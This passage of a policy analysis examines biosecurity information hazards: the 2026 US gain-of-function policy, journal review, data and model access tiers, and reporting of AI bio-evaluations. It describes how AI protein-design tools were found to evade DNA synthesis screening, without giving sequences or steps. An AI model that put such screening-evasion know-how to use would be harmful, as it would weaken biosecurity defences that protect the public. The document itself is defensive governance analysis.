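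The replacement policy took more than fourteen months, and the White House approved it on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes, or risks making, a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on potential consequences. Borderline proposals go to a single independent body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

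The policy is much firmer about which experiments to fund than about what to publish. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions, any limits the funder placed on sharing information, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors may therefore not give this information to a journal that doesn't ask for it. ASPR says the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

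The more binding controls again come through the grant. Before an agency can fund borderline work, the investigator and a review committee at the institution must write a plan for reducing its risks. ASPR's list of possible safeguards includes telling journal publishers before submitting a manuscript and managing how information is shared. The investigator must follow the approved plan as a condition of funding. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The grant stage is a sensible time to set these limits, because authors learn of them before they have a finished paper and a career interest in publishing it. But this depends on someone foreseeing the hazard, and troubling results are often unexpected. The policy tries to address this by requiring scientists to stop work and notify the funder within 24 hours if their research may have crossed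 the policy's threshold.

Purely computational research is mostly outside the ban. Scientists may build biological models and use them to design novel agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in a way that meets the definition, even if the design came from a computer.

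The line between designing and making is a reasonable one for preventing accidents, since only physical material can escape from a laboratory. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired an earlier National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, argued at the National Academies workshop that designs on a computer are only hypotheses until someone turns them into physical material. The line works less well for information hazards, because a team may publish a design it has no intention of building, and a reader with no federal grant may try to build it.

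The policy also largely does not cover private work. It only encourages institutions without federal life-science funding to follow equivalent procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later seek federal money. ASPR says that stopping all such research would require further legislation, and that a working group will explore rules for privately funded projects.

The replacement policy also can't fully operate until agencies issue their guidance. It gives them 180 days, which runs to January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the period as 120 days, which would end in November 2026, but the policy's 120-day deadline is for listing the foreign entities of concern. NIH is keeping the projects it has flagged on hold until the guidance and the independent review body are in place.

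### Whether journals are the right place to decide

The 2024 policy's request for guidance on computational research led to the National Academies workshop, which 250 people attended on 3 and 4 April 2025. A month later, the executive order removed the policy. The workshop proceedings record individuals' comments, not joint recommendations, but they are a good guide to where informed people disagree.

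Journals normally expect authors to release their data and code. Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the workshop, said editors often refuse when authors ask to withhold data because it is intellectual property, but make exceptions for privacy and biosecurity. They handle the biosecurity cases one at a time, usually by consulting several experts. She conceded that journals "don't really have a good general solution".

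Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this informal method could work, and he gave the National Academies workshop two examples. An editor at *Science* who received work on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, had no specific policy to follow. She consulted experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the paper contained. An editor at *Nature* followed a similar process for work on yeast that could make opiates and decided not to limit anything. Oye concluded that attentive editors and authors can work out what makes sense together, provided both are trustworthy. That is a large condition, and it means the method's results will vary with the people involved.

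After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology created a committee to give DURC papers an extra review. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. This may mean that seriously dangerous papers are rare, or that editors are reluctant to refuse finished work. Imperiale thought publication was "way too late in the process" to stop something, and worried that authors would try one journal after another until one accepted their paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press believed that journals can and should act as gatekeepers, but wanted the assessment to begin much earlier.

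Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, described a case in which the checks failed. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues used their own AI model to show that software for finding medicines could also design toxic chemicals. They then wrote an article about the work. Despite reviews and efforts to censor the text, it went online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People later contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology maliciously, and he refused. He told the National Academies workshop that he had received no training in dual-use research and, as the company's owner, had nobody above him to object. Journal review would have come after the talk in any case.

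Trying to contain a paper that is already public can create an attention hazard. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv, a preprint server that receives about 20,000 papers a month, said that removing or altering a paper over security concerns can draw attention to it, so leaving it alone is sometimes safer.

Participants suggested many ways of moving the decision earlier. Most projects could pass through a quick check, and a "yes" to a few key questions would lead to a fuller review. Researchers could register their plans and risk assessments before starting, and receive academic credit for doing so. An official advisory group could answer questions about particular cases. Repositories could hold sensitive material and give it only to vetted scientists. The hard part was deciding who would do all this, and responsibility for the decision remains unclear. Many participants wanted researchers to bear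 more responsibility, but Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository, thought they should not have to create and run such a system. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, said funders are less able than researchers to analyse the risks. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected government funders to turn to research institutions for advice. Imperiale said that most biologists know little about the dangers, and that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention before joining NSABB.

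They also disagreed about whether research should be open by default. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted openness by default, with controls only for very specific needs, as in the National Academies report. Imperiale questioned that default because potentially dangerous work is cheaper and available to far more people than it was decades ago. He noted that scientists already accept controls on patient data.

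Sever hoped that authors could release a little at a time and decide as they went how much more to reveal. Brase doubted that this would work for something like a biological design system, which a person either can or cannot use, and added that the developer loses control once anybody has it. Sever was probably thinking of papers and Brase of software. A paper is fairly easy to divide into a summary, a dataset and a set of methods, but a working program is much harder to release in parts.

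Sigurðsson was the most pessimistic about what restriction could achieve. He thought it was usually futile because science moves fast and restrictions mostly delay the spread of information. Another participant saw delay as the point, because it could give countermeasure research a head start. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it, and a project led by Microsoft is a detailed example.

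### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that open-source AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to flag them. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that results varied by product before the software was updated, and that some products flagged barely any of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updates greatly improved detection.

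Horvitz and Wittmann borrowed their approach from computer security, where people who discover a flaw commonly keep it secret until the software's makers have fixed it. They approached two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and shared their account with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. They then assembled a team that included makers of screening software. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they decided whom to tell. Jake Beal of the defence contractor RTX BBN, who worked on the fix, asked how dangerous the information was and who could safely know it. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the information to be included.

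That rule is attractive because telling such people gives them little they could not find out themselves. However, it doesn't account for whether they can be trusted to keep quiet. The rule was probably safe here because most of the people concerned worked on preventing misuse.

According to Wittmann, the main screening products had an initial fix within a week or two. The team then spent months checking whether it worked for proteins other than the one they had started with, eventually testing 72. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential collaboration lasted ten months. In about July 2024, the team informed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, and directed them to the updated software. The team released a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published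 the final paper on 2 October 2025.

The delay looks justified. Announcing the weakness in October 2023 would have told attackers about it before suppliers could respond, and announcing it after the first repair would have been risky until someone had checked that the repair worked more generally. But suppliers outside the circle that did not use the main products presumably continued with weaker screening for most of a year without knowing it. Microsoft Research says that organisations have adopted the repairs globally, but the consortium has only some 40 members, and Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University told the National Academies workshop that hundreds of companies now synthesise DNA. Publication still exposes any supplier that has not adopted the repairs.

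Repairing the software was easier than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to put in it and how to release it. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) recalled hearing both that people should never share such information, because the consequences could be catastrophic, and that nobody can build defences without it.

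The team settled on a version that withheld the more sensitive details and explained why, but the reviewers at *Science* asked for some of those details. An ordinary redaction would have failed at this point, much as it had with H5N1, so the team looked for a way to make the details available to other scientists without publishing them in the paper.

### How the withheld details are shared

The solution was managed access. IBBIS holds the data and code, and applicants must show who they are and why they want the material. Alexanian told Microsoft Research that, for each item, the authors had asked whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what was already available. As a result, they could publish more than they had expected, and the *Science* paper contains much that the preprint had left out.

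They sorted the rest by how much easier it might make an attacker's work:

- the redesigned protein sequences, which would spare someone the effort of setting up the tools
- those sequences together with the results showing which ones the screening software had flagged
- the complete code, which other scientists might want in order to reproduce the results or build better screening

An applicant gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it. Rejected applicants are told why and can respond. Alexanian said that the way DNA suppliers check their customers inspired the process, and that it starts from what should rule a person out. The requirements should not be hard to meet for someone who has a reason for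 wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one.

The arrangement also makes more provision for the long term than most. It allows material to be declassified when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity, following the model of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The succession plan and endowment matter because a restricted dataset is useless to science if the person who handles requests for it leaves and nobody replaces them.

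*Science* accepted the plan. Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. Journals had agreed to withhold details before, as one did with the supposed new botulinum toxin in 2013, but this plan added a standing way for other scientists to request them.

Several differences may explain why this was possible when the US government could not manage something similar in 2012. IBBIS is a private body, so freedom-of-information law is less of a threat. The Paraphrase team wanted the restrictions and had more than a year to design them, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already submitted finished papers to journals. The stakes were probably lower too, since the team had only computer designs and predictions, while the H5N1 groups had working viruses. Some legal risk may remain, because sending restricted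 technical files to a scientist in another country could raise the same export-control question that Fouchier faced.

The project shows that managed access can satisfy a leading journal. It is less clear that managed access would work in another case like H5N1, where hundreds of health laboratories might urgently need the details and a single leak could be disastrous.

### Objections to managed access

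Many scientists will dislike a paper they cannot fully check. Readers of the *Science* article can follow its argument but must apply for some of the material behind it. The authors reply that vetted researchers can replicate and extend the work, which is more than an ordinary redacted paper allows. They can also point to the value of publishing real data. Alexanian said that signatories to a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the study far more convincing than earlier warnings, which had often contained little data.

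I would judge this reply by the detailed terms, especially whether a critic who finds an error may publish enough to prove it.

 A promise of non-disclosure protects the public only if it leaves room for that.

Another objection is that the restrictions stop very little. The AI tools behind the study are open-source, and the team assumed that a skilled person could repeat the experiment in hours. Alexanian said that publishing the files would not necessarily lead to widespread misuse, but might make it easier for someone who wanted to do harm. The restrictions therefore help mainly by slowing down people with less skill. The size of that benefit is hard to establish because, as James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop, nobody can responsibly make the proteins to test whether they would work as weapons. Brase's warning about losing control also applies, since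 a file cannot be recalled once someone has copied it, even under a signed agreement.

Control over access is a more awkward problem. Microsoft led the research and endowed IBBIS, the organisation that decides who may examine the withheld parts. Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, is also one of the paper's authors. None of this suggests bad faith, and few people understand the material. But a sceptic who wants to show that the paper is wrong has to apply to an organisation with ties to the study. Giving applicants reasons for a refusal helps, though Alexanian's account has them sending their reply back to IBBIS. Letting them appeal to someone with no connection to the study would be a simple improvement.

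Applicants from poorer or less familiar institutions may also fare worse, even under rules that look neutral. A reviewer can quickly confirm that someone works at a well-known university, but may struggle to do so for a small public laboratory with an outdated website. Vinson suggested asking less-resourced scientists to help design access rules, and other participants at the National Academies workshop wanted international collaboration so that the guidelines would not simply reflect American practice. IBBIS's willingness to consider people without an institution is a good start. To judge how the scheme works in practice, outsiders would need to know how many people have applied since October 2025, how many were admitted, how long they waited and which countries they applied from. These figures would also help IBBIS, since Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and asked unsuccessful applicants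 to say what went wrong.

Few research groups could copy the whole arrangement. Microsoft could fund an endowment and spend nearly two years deliberating, but a doctoral student with an alarming result could not. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that managed access would be expensive, that academics and small start-ups lack the resources, and that government funders would have to help pay. Agreed categories such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels could save some of the time by settling in advance how tightly to control a given kind of data. IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other holders of hazardous information when the paper came out. If those holders can reuse IBBIS's forms, committee and agreements, the next team should need far less than a year and a half.

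## Restricting pathogen data and biological AI models

Data can be an information hazard even if no reader could misuse it directly, because it could be used to train a biological AI model. A spreadsheet of measurements on thousands of virus variants would mean little to most readers, but a model trained on it might learn what makes some variants more harmful than others, then make predictions about variants nobody has studied. People usually judge a hazardous file by how much it would help someone who reads it, which misses this danger.

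Biological AI models depend heavily on data because nobody understands biology well enough to program its rules. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) contrasts biology with chess and Go, where an AI system can improve without further data because the rules are fully known. A biological model has to learn the rules from examples. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) cite an interviewee who described such a tool as simply a condensed form of its training data.

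Data may also be easier to control than the code and computing power used to build a model. Code and computing power are widely available, but measuring how a pathogen behaves takes a laboratory, money and expertise. A rule for new data would therefore apply to a limited number of laboratories, while a rule for software would have to cover anyone with a powerful enough computer.

### Leaving viral data out of training

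Some developers already consider viral data too risky to train on. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left out viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests as a result, and that Evo 2 did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect people.

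*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment with similar results. The experiment used protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained with different sets of viral proteins removed from the data. In models with at least 35 million parameters, removing viral proteins worsened predictions of viral sequences but not of others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove one ability without harming the rest, although predicting a sequence is a long way from designing a virus that works. In *ViroBench*, a set of tests for models that read viral genomes, Dong (2026) found that the variety of viruses in the training data mattered more than the size of the model.

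Some developers have cited this kind of filtering as a reason to release their models openly. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), such filtering is effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

Voluntary exclusion is also limited because one developer's choice does not bind others. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the Bloomfield paper, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. The excluded data stay on the web for others to use. She wants legitimate researchers to have access, but objects to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads them.

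### Five levels for new data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 5 February 2026), Bloomfield, Pannu and their colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory. The companion paper gives more technical detail.

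| Level | What it covers, in general terms | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None, though the holder may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses likely to cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of the user's identity |
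| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

Each level adds security measures to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the data holder logs who downloads what, limits how much each user can download and watches for unusual activity. BDL-2 adds hardware keys for logging in and watermarks that could help trace a leaked copy. BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would be kept in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers run their own code and take away only results that the operator has checked. Health researchers already use patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that these health systems have not hosted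 large AI training runs and that several of the security tools they propose are immature. They also do not explain how pre-screening at BDL-4 differs from approval at BDL-3.

The proposal would leave the vast majority of biological data at BDL-0, both to protect open science and because governments should be wary of restricting expression. The restrictions would also cover only newly created data. Even so, BDL-1 is broader than the phrase "narrow subset" suggests, since the published definition would include a new sequence from a virus that infects tomatoes. The phrase fits the top levels much better. BDL-1's breadth is tolerable only if getting access to the data is about as easy as opening an account.

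More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but the companion paper says only that they supported the general idea.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would set rules for which virus families, kinds of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists and committees could appeal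 to an independent body.

The deadline and the appeal are meant to avoid problems seen with access to human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to consider a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and applicants have little or no way to challenge them. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral regulator, because NIH both funds research and oversees it. They want the rules to bind private companies as well as grant holders.

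Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies on dual-use research for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague. Yet their own definitions of all four restricted levels use the same phrase. They describe their categories as preliminary and leave it to the board to make them objective, which is reasonable but postpones the hardest part of the work.

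Suppose a university laboratory plans to compare several hundred strains of a livestock virus that occasionally infects farm workers, recording each strain's sequence and how ill it makes animals. The lead scientist regards this as an animal-health project and proposes BDL-2. Her institution's committee, which must reply within a fixed period, say 30 days, chooses BDL-3 because the virus can infect people and the study links sequences to disease severity. She could appeal, but she accepts the higher level and pays for space in a trusted research environment.

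A year later, a vaccine researcher at a small public institute abroad asks to use the data to train a model that predicts which strains vaccine makers should work on first. At BDL-2 she would have had to prove who she was, but at BDL-3 somebody must also approve her project. The operator of the secure system has never heard of her institute and refuses. She appeals to the independent body with letters from her funder and her country's agriculture ministry, and it overturns the refusal.

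She can now send her code to the secure system and train the model there. She can publish her ranking of strains once the operator has checked the output. But if the operator classes the data as highly hazardous, she cannot remove the model from the system, and anyone who wants to test it must also apply for access. The operator's refusal is the least certain step in this example, because Bloomfield and colleagues specify who classifies data but are much vaguer about who decides on each request to use them.

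### Access to the models themselves

Controls on new data don't restrict models that developers have already trained. Carter and Butchello address those models in a framework based on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop in September 2025. They start from the fact that a developer can share a model in more than one way.

Releasing the full model means handing over its code, its training data and its weights, which are the parameter values it ended up with after training. The recipient can then change it, remove any safeguards and pass it on. The alternative is an application programming interface (API), through which people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow access through an API with lighter checks than they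 would require for the full model:

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

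Developers would set the risk level themselves, preferably with help from biosecurity experts. They would first compare the tool with a list of ways people might misuse tools of its type, adapted from work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They would then consider whether the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. Any of these might justify a higher risk level.

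In the framework's examples, a model that predicts whether proteins will bind to one another is at level 1. A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory is at level 2, and a model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy is at level 3. A level 4 model might be one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of how variants behave. The narrow gene-therapy model ranks above the general one, which suggests that Carter and Butchello worry more about directly relevant abilities than about breadth.

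The checks on users also become stricter in stages. At the lightest stage, the developer automatically verifies an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who needs a reason for access might have to show identification or join a video call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would also look at funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often require more for their riskiest orders, including a signature from a biosafety officer, which is sensible because they ship physical material.

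These checks are modest, but they would change common practice. Developers typically release biological models openly, and under this scheme they could no longer release a general model at level 2 in full to anonymous users. A few companies already limit access in similar ways, for both commercial and safety reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The company behind ESM3 offers the model through an API and openly releases a smaller version for academic research.

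Self-assessment is a weakness of this framework, as it was of RAND's procedure for judging findings. A developer who wants many users has an incentive to choose a low level, and most developers in the case studies had judged their tools' risks ad hoc, with little guidance. The framework has no equivalent of the Pathogen Data Board to correct their assessments.

University developers also have career and financial reasons to avoid the scheme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post comparing the two proposals, was written by an academic who sits on promotion committees at the University of Virginia. These committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software, and most still would not see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. Hosting a model also costs money long after a grant has ended. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders provide free or cheap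 computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for shared platforms to check users for them. That would deal with the cost, but promotion committees would still have to change what they reward.

Each proposal partly depends on the other. Withholding a model's weights achieves less if its code and training data are public, because a competent group with enough computing power could train an equivalent. Restricting the data also achieves less if anyone can download a model already trained on it.

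### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

The most serious scientific objection to data controls comes from the National Academies' report. It concluded that nobody can identify in advance particular data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting something dangerous, such as greater virulence, but still let it predict something useful and related, such as whether a virus that carries a vaccine is harmless. Researchers cannot easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. The main option left is to exclude large amounts of data. The report judged this more likely to hinder research, and impractical because the best models learn from all the data available.

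Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this problem. Their levels apply to whole categories of data, so nobody has to identify the individual data points that create the risk, and approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data. The filtering experiments also suggest that removing a broad category weakens the matching ability. But a category broad enough to have this effect will include a lot of useful data, and the people who need those data will face delays and paperwork.

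The secure environments also limit what researchers can do with the models they build. The National Academies' report describes *All of Us*, an American health research programme that lets scientists build models inside its system but not take them out. The report expresses doubt that this arrangement would suit data for training AI, but presents it as evidence that an institution can keep everything from the data to the finished tool inside its own system. Bloomfield and colleagues would likewise bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Vaccine designers might manage with remote access to a model, but the restriction would seriously hinder scientists who want to study its inner workings or build on it.

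The levels may be in the wrong order. Their order rests on the assumption that a model needs functional data (measurements of what a virus does) to learn the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their scheme would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. Much of the danger would then come from BDL-1 data, which has the lightest proposed controls and is already plentiful in public databases.

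Researchers could help settle this by training the same model with and without a given type of data and comparing the results, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. But a ranking of the datasets that add most to dangerous abilities would also help attackers work out which data to look for, so the board would have to decide how much of its evidence to publish.

### Sharing data in an outbreak

Rules that are tolerable in ordinary times could be harmful at the start of an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a second post by the University of Virginia blogger, tests that exception against the events of early 2020.

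Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. The blogger thinks much of this work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel that might not yet have met would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions when nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

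The objection is strong, and it applies to lower levels of the scale than the blogger suggests, because even the first genome would have been BDL-1 data under the published definitions. But light controls need not be slow. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza and other viral genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Delay is mainly a problem at the higher levels, where somebody has to approve each use.

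One solution would be to make the exception automatic. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority reports a cluster of human cases caused by a new pathogen, and return only if a panel votes to restore them. Some false alarms would then release data permanently. That seems acceptable for basic data on a virus that is already infecting people. It is harder to justify for BDL-4 data on changes that would make the virus more dangerous, and the board could reasonably still require a fast human decision before releasing those.

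### Data that are already public

Restricting new data does not remove data that are already public. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that U.S. rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins restrict who may possess them but not who may read their sequences. Many of those sequences are available in GenBank, a public database run by NIH.

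Bloomfield and colleagues accept this limit by covering only new data. They base their case on future data because laboratories are producing pathogen data faster and in greater detail. Carter and Butchello also describe data as a key bottleneck for tools relevant to misuse. Controls introduced now could prevent much of the harm if the measurements that would make a model dangerous mostly do not exist yet, but they would come too late to do much good if existing sequences are enough. This same uncertainty about sequences and functional data matters more to the case for the scheme than how it is administered.

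Judd points out that several datasets may each carry little risk but reveal something sensitive about a pathogen when someone combines them. Any system of levels has to deal with this problem, and a committee that classifies one project at a time could miss it. Judd proposes a shared federal system to monitor activity across datasets, which might catch such combinations but would also mean watching scientists more closely.

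### Who might lose access

Like IBBIS's scheme for the Paraphrase data, checks on users may shut out scientists at newer or poorer organisations. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason. One thought a person, not an automated system, should judge the information that users provide. The *Science* article quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) also calls on governments to make sure that biosecurity concerns do not exclude researchers at less wealthy institutions or in less wealthy nations.

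Carter and Butchello reply that an open model is not necessarily accessible. A scientist without powerful computers or programming skills can do little with its code and weights, but may be able to use it through a well-designed API. This is a good answer for many users, but it does not help those who want to adapt a model to local diseases unless the API allows it, and the host can still cut off their access.

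Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform hosted by an American national laboratory. One interviewee said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Checking users through their institutions might reduce the personal details that a host has to collect. *All of Us* relies on contracts with institutions (more than 1,000 by December 2024) and on training and an examination for each user. *Know your scientist* (2026) similarly proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff, a system inspired by banks' checks against money laundering. These schemes still need a route for scientists whose employers have not signed up.

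International differences also weaken the controls, because restricting a dataset in one country gives defenders little protection if another country publishes its equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. According to the summary of Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, the United States generates most of the data that would fall into the higher levels. An American rule could therefore achieve a good deal alone, but it would also put American officials in charge of data that the rest of the world needs.

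### Adoption so far

No government appears to have adopted either scheme as of October 2026. In the United States, a commission set up by Congress recommended in 2025 a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access to federally funded datasets. Judd wrote in May 2026 that no legislation had implemented it, and proposed a pilot at the Department of Energy with different levels of access depending on how sensitive the data are. The pilot would provide some of the infrastructure that the BDL scheme needs, but would not define the scheme's levels.

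The British government is considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data, according to *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Straits Times).

Among funders, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, has come closest to adopting NTI's four levels, though it supports only the general approach. It has committed to a platform that would give broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. CEPI describes managed access as a foundation for the platform's security and is still developing the rules.

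As a stopgap, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that NIH attach data rules to its grants, which it could do before Congress acts. These rules would cover many of the university laboratories that produce pathogen data, but not companies that work without federal money.

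## Reporting tests of what AI models can do in biology

Developers of general-purpose models test what the models can do in biology before release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card or model card. Outsiders use the cards to judge whether a release was reasonable. But an attacker might learn from a full account of the tests which model to choose and which parts of a harmful project it could help with.

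The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed dividing this information into tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The document covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming (attempts by testers to get harmful help from a model) and uplift studies. It takes a precautionary approach, under which information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The Forum's *Publications* page listed no revised version as of July 2026.

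### Public, trusted and private

The brief sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. For eight of them, the right tier may depend on what the test finds.

| Tier | Usual place regardless of the result | May move depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific field; general methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; who took part; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
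| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; how testers enhanced the model |
| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

The public tier should let scientists judge a study without learning how to misuse the model. Testers who use a public benchmark should report its methods and results in full. For other benchmarks, they should print one sample question, removing hazardous details such as the name of a virus if necessary. Studies with human participants should describe the participants' expertise, because a result from trained virologists may not apply to beginners.

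Trusted networks include government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Their members may see a full threat model, a specific account of who might attack, how, and where AI would help. Experts need that account to check whether a test measured the right ability, but an attacker could also use it as a plan. For the gravest threats, the Forum would keep even the threat model mostly private.

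The private tier is for those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency. They can be told how to exploit a particular weakness, and can tell others once it is fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months. Training data that improve a model's performance in biology stay private for both commercial and security reasons, though a developer may announce that it left out virology data. Private test datasets also belong in this tier, but the Forum sees some value in evaluators sharing them with one another.

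The brief is less clear than the table suggests about how a test's results should affect what to publish. Its footnotes say that an alarming result might also justify withholding the exact branch of biology or details about the participants, though it marks neither as dependent on the result. It also gives conflicting advice about whether to name a public model when a test finds an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. One passage recommends naming public models so that outside security experts can help, while another says not to publish a model's name if the test found such a weakness.

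The Forum's experts disagreed about whether testers should publish how they had enhanced a model. Enhancements include fine-tuning, which is further training, and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. Many experts favored publishing these details, but others thought this would draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people bring them out. Without enough agreement, the Forum put the details in the trusted tier, but suggested that testers could still publish the hours they had spent or general principles such as the use of tools.

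A model's low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Publishing the hours they spent would help readers distinguish an afternoon of testing from three months, and would give an attacker very little help.

### Sorting a published trial into the tiers

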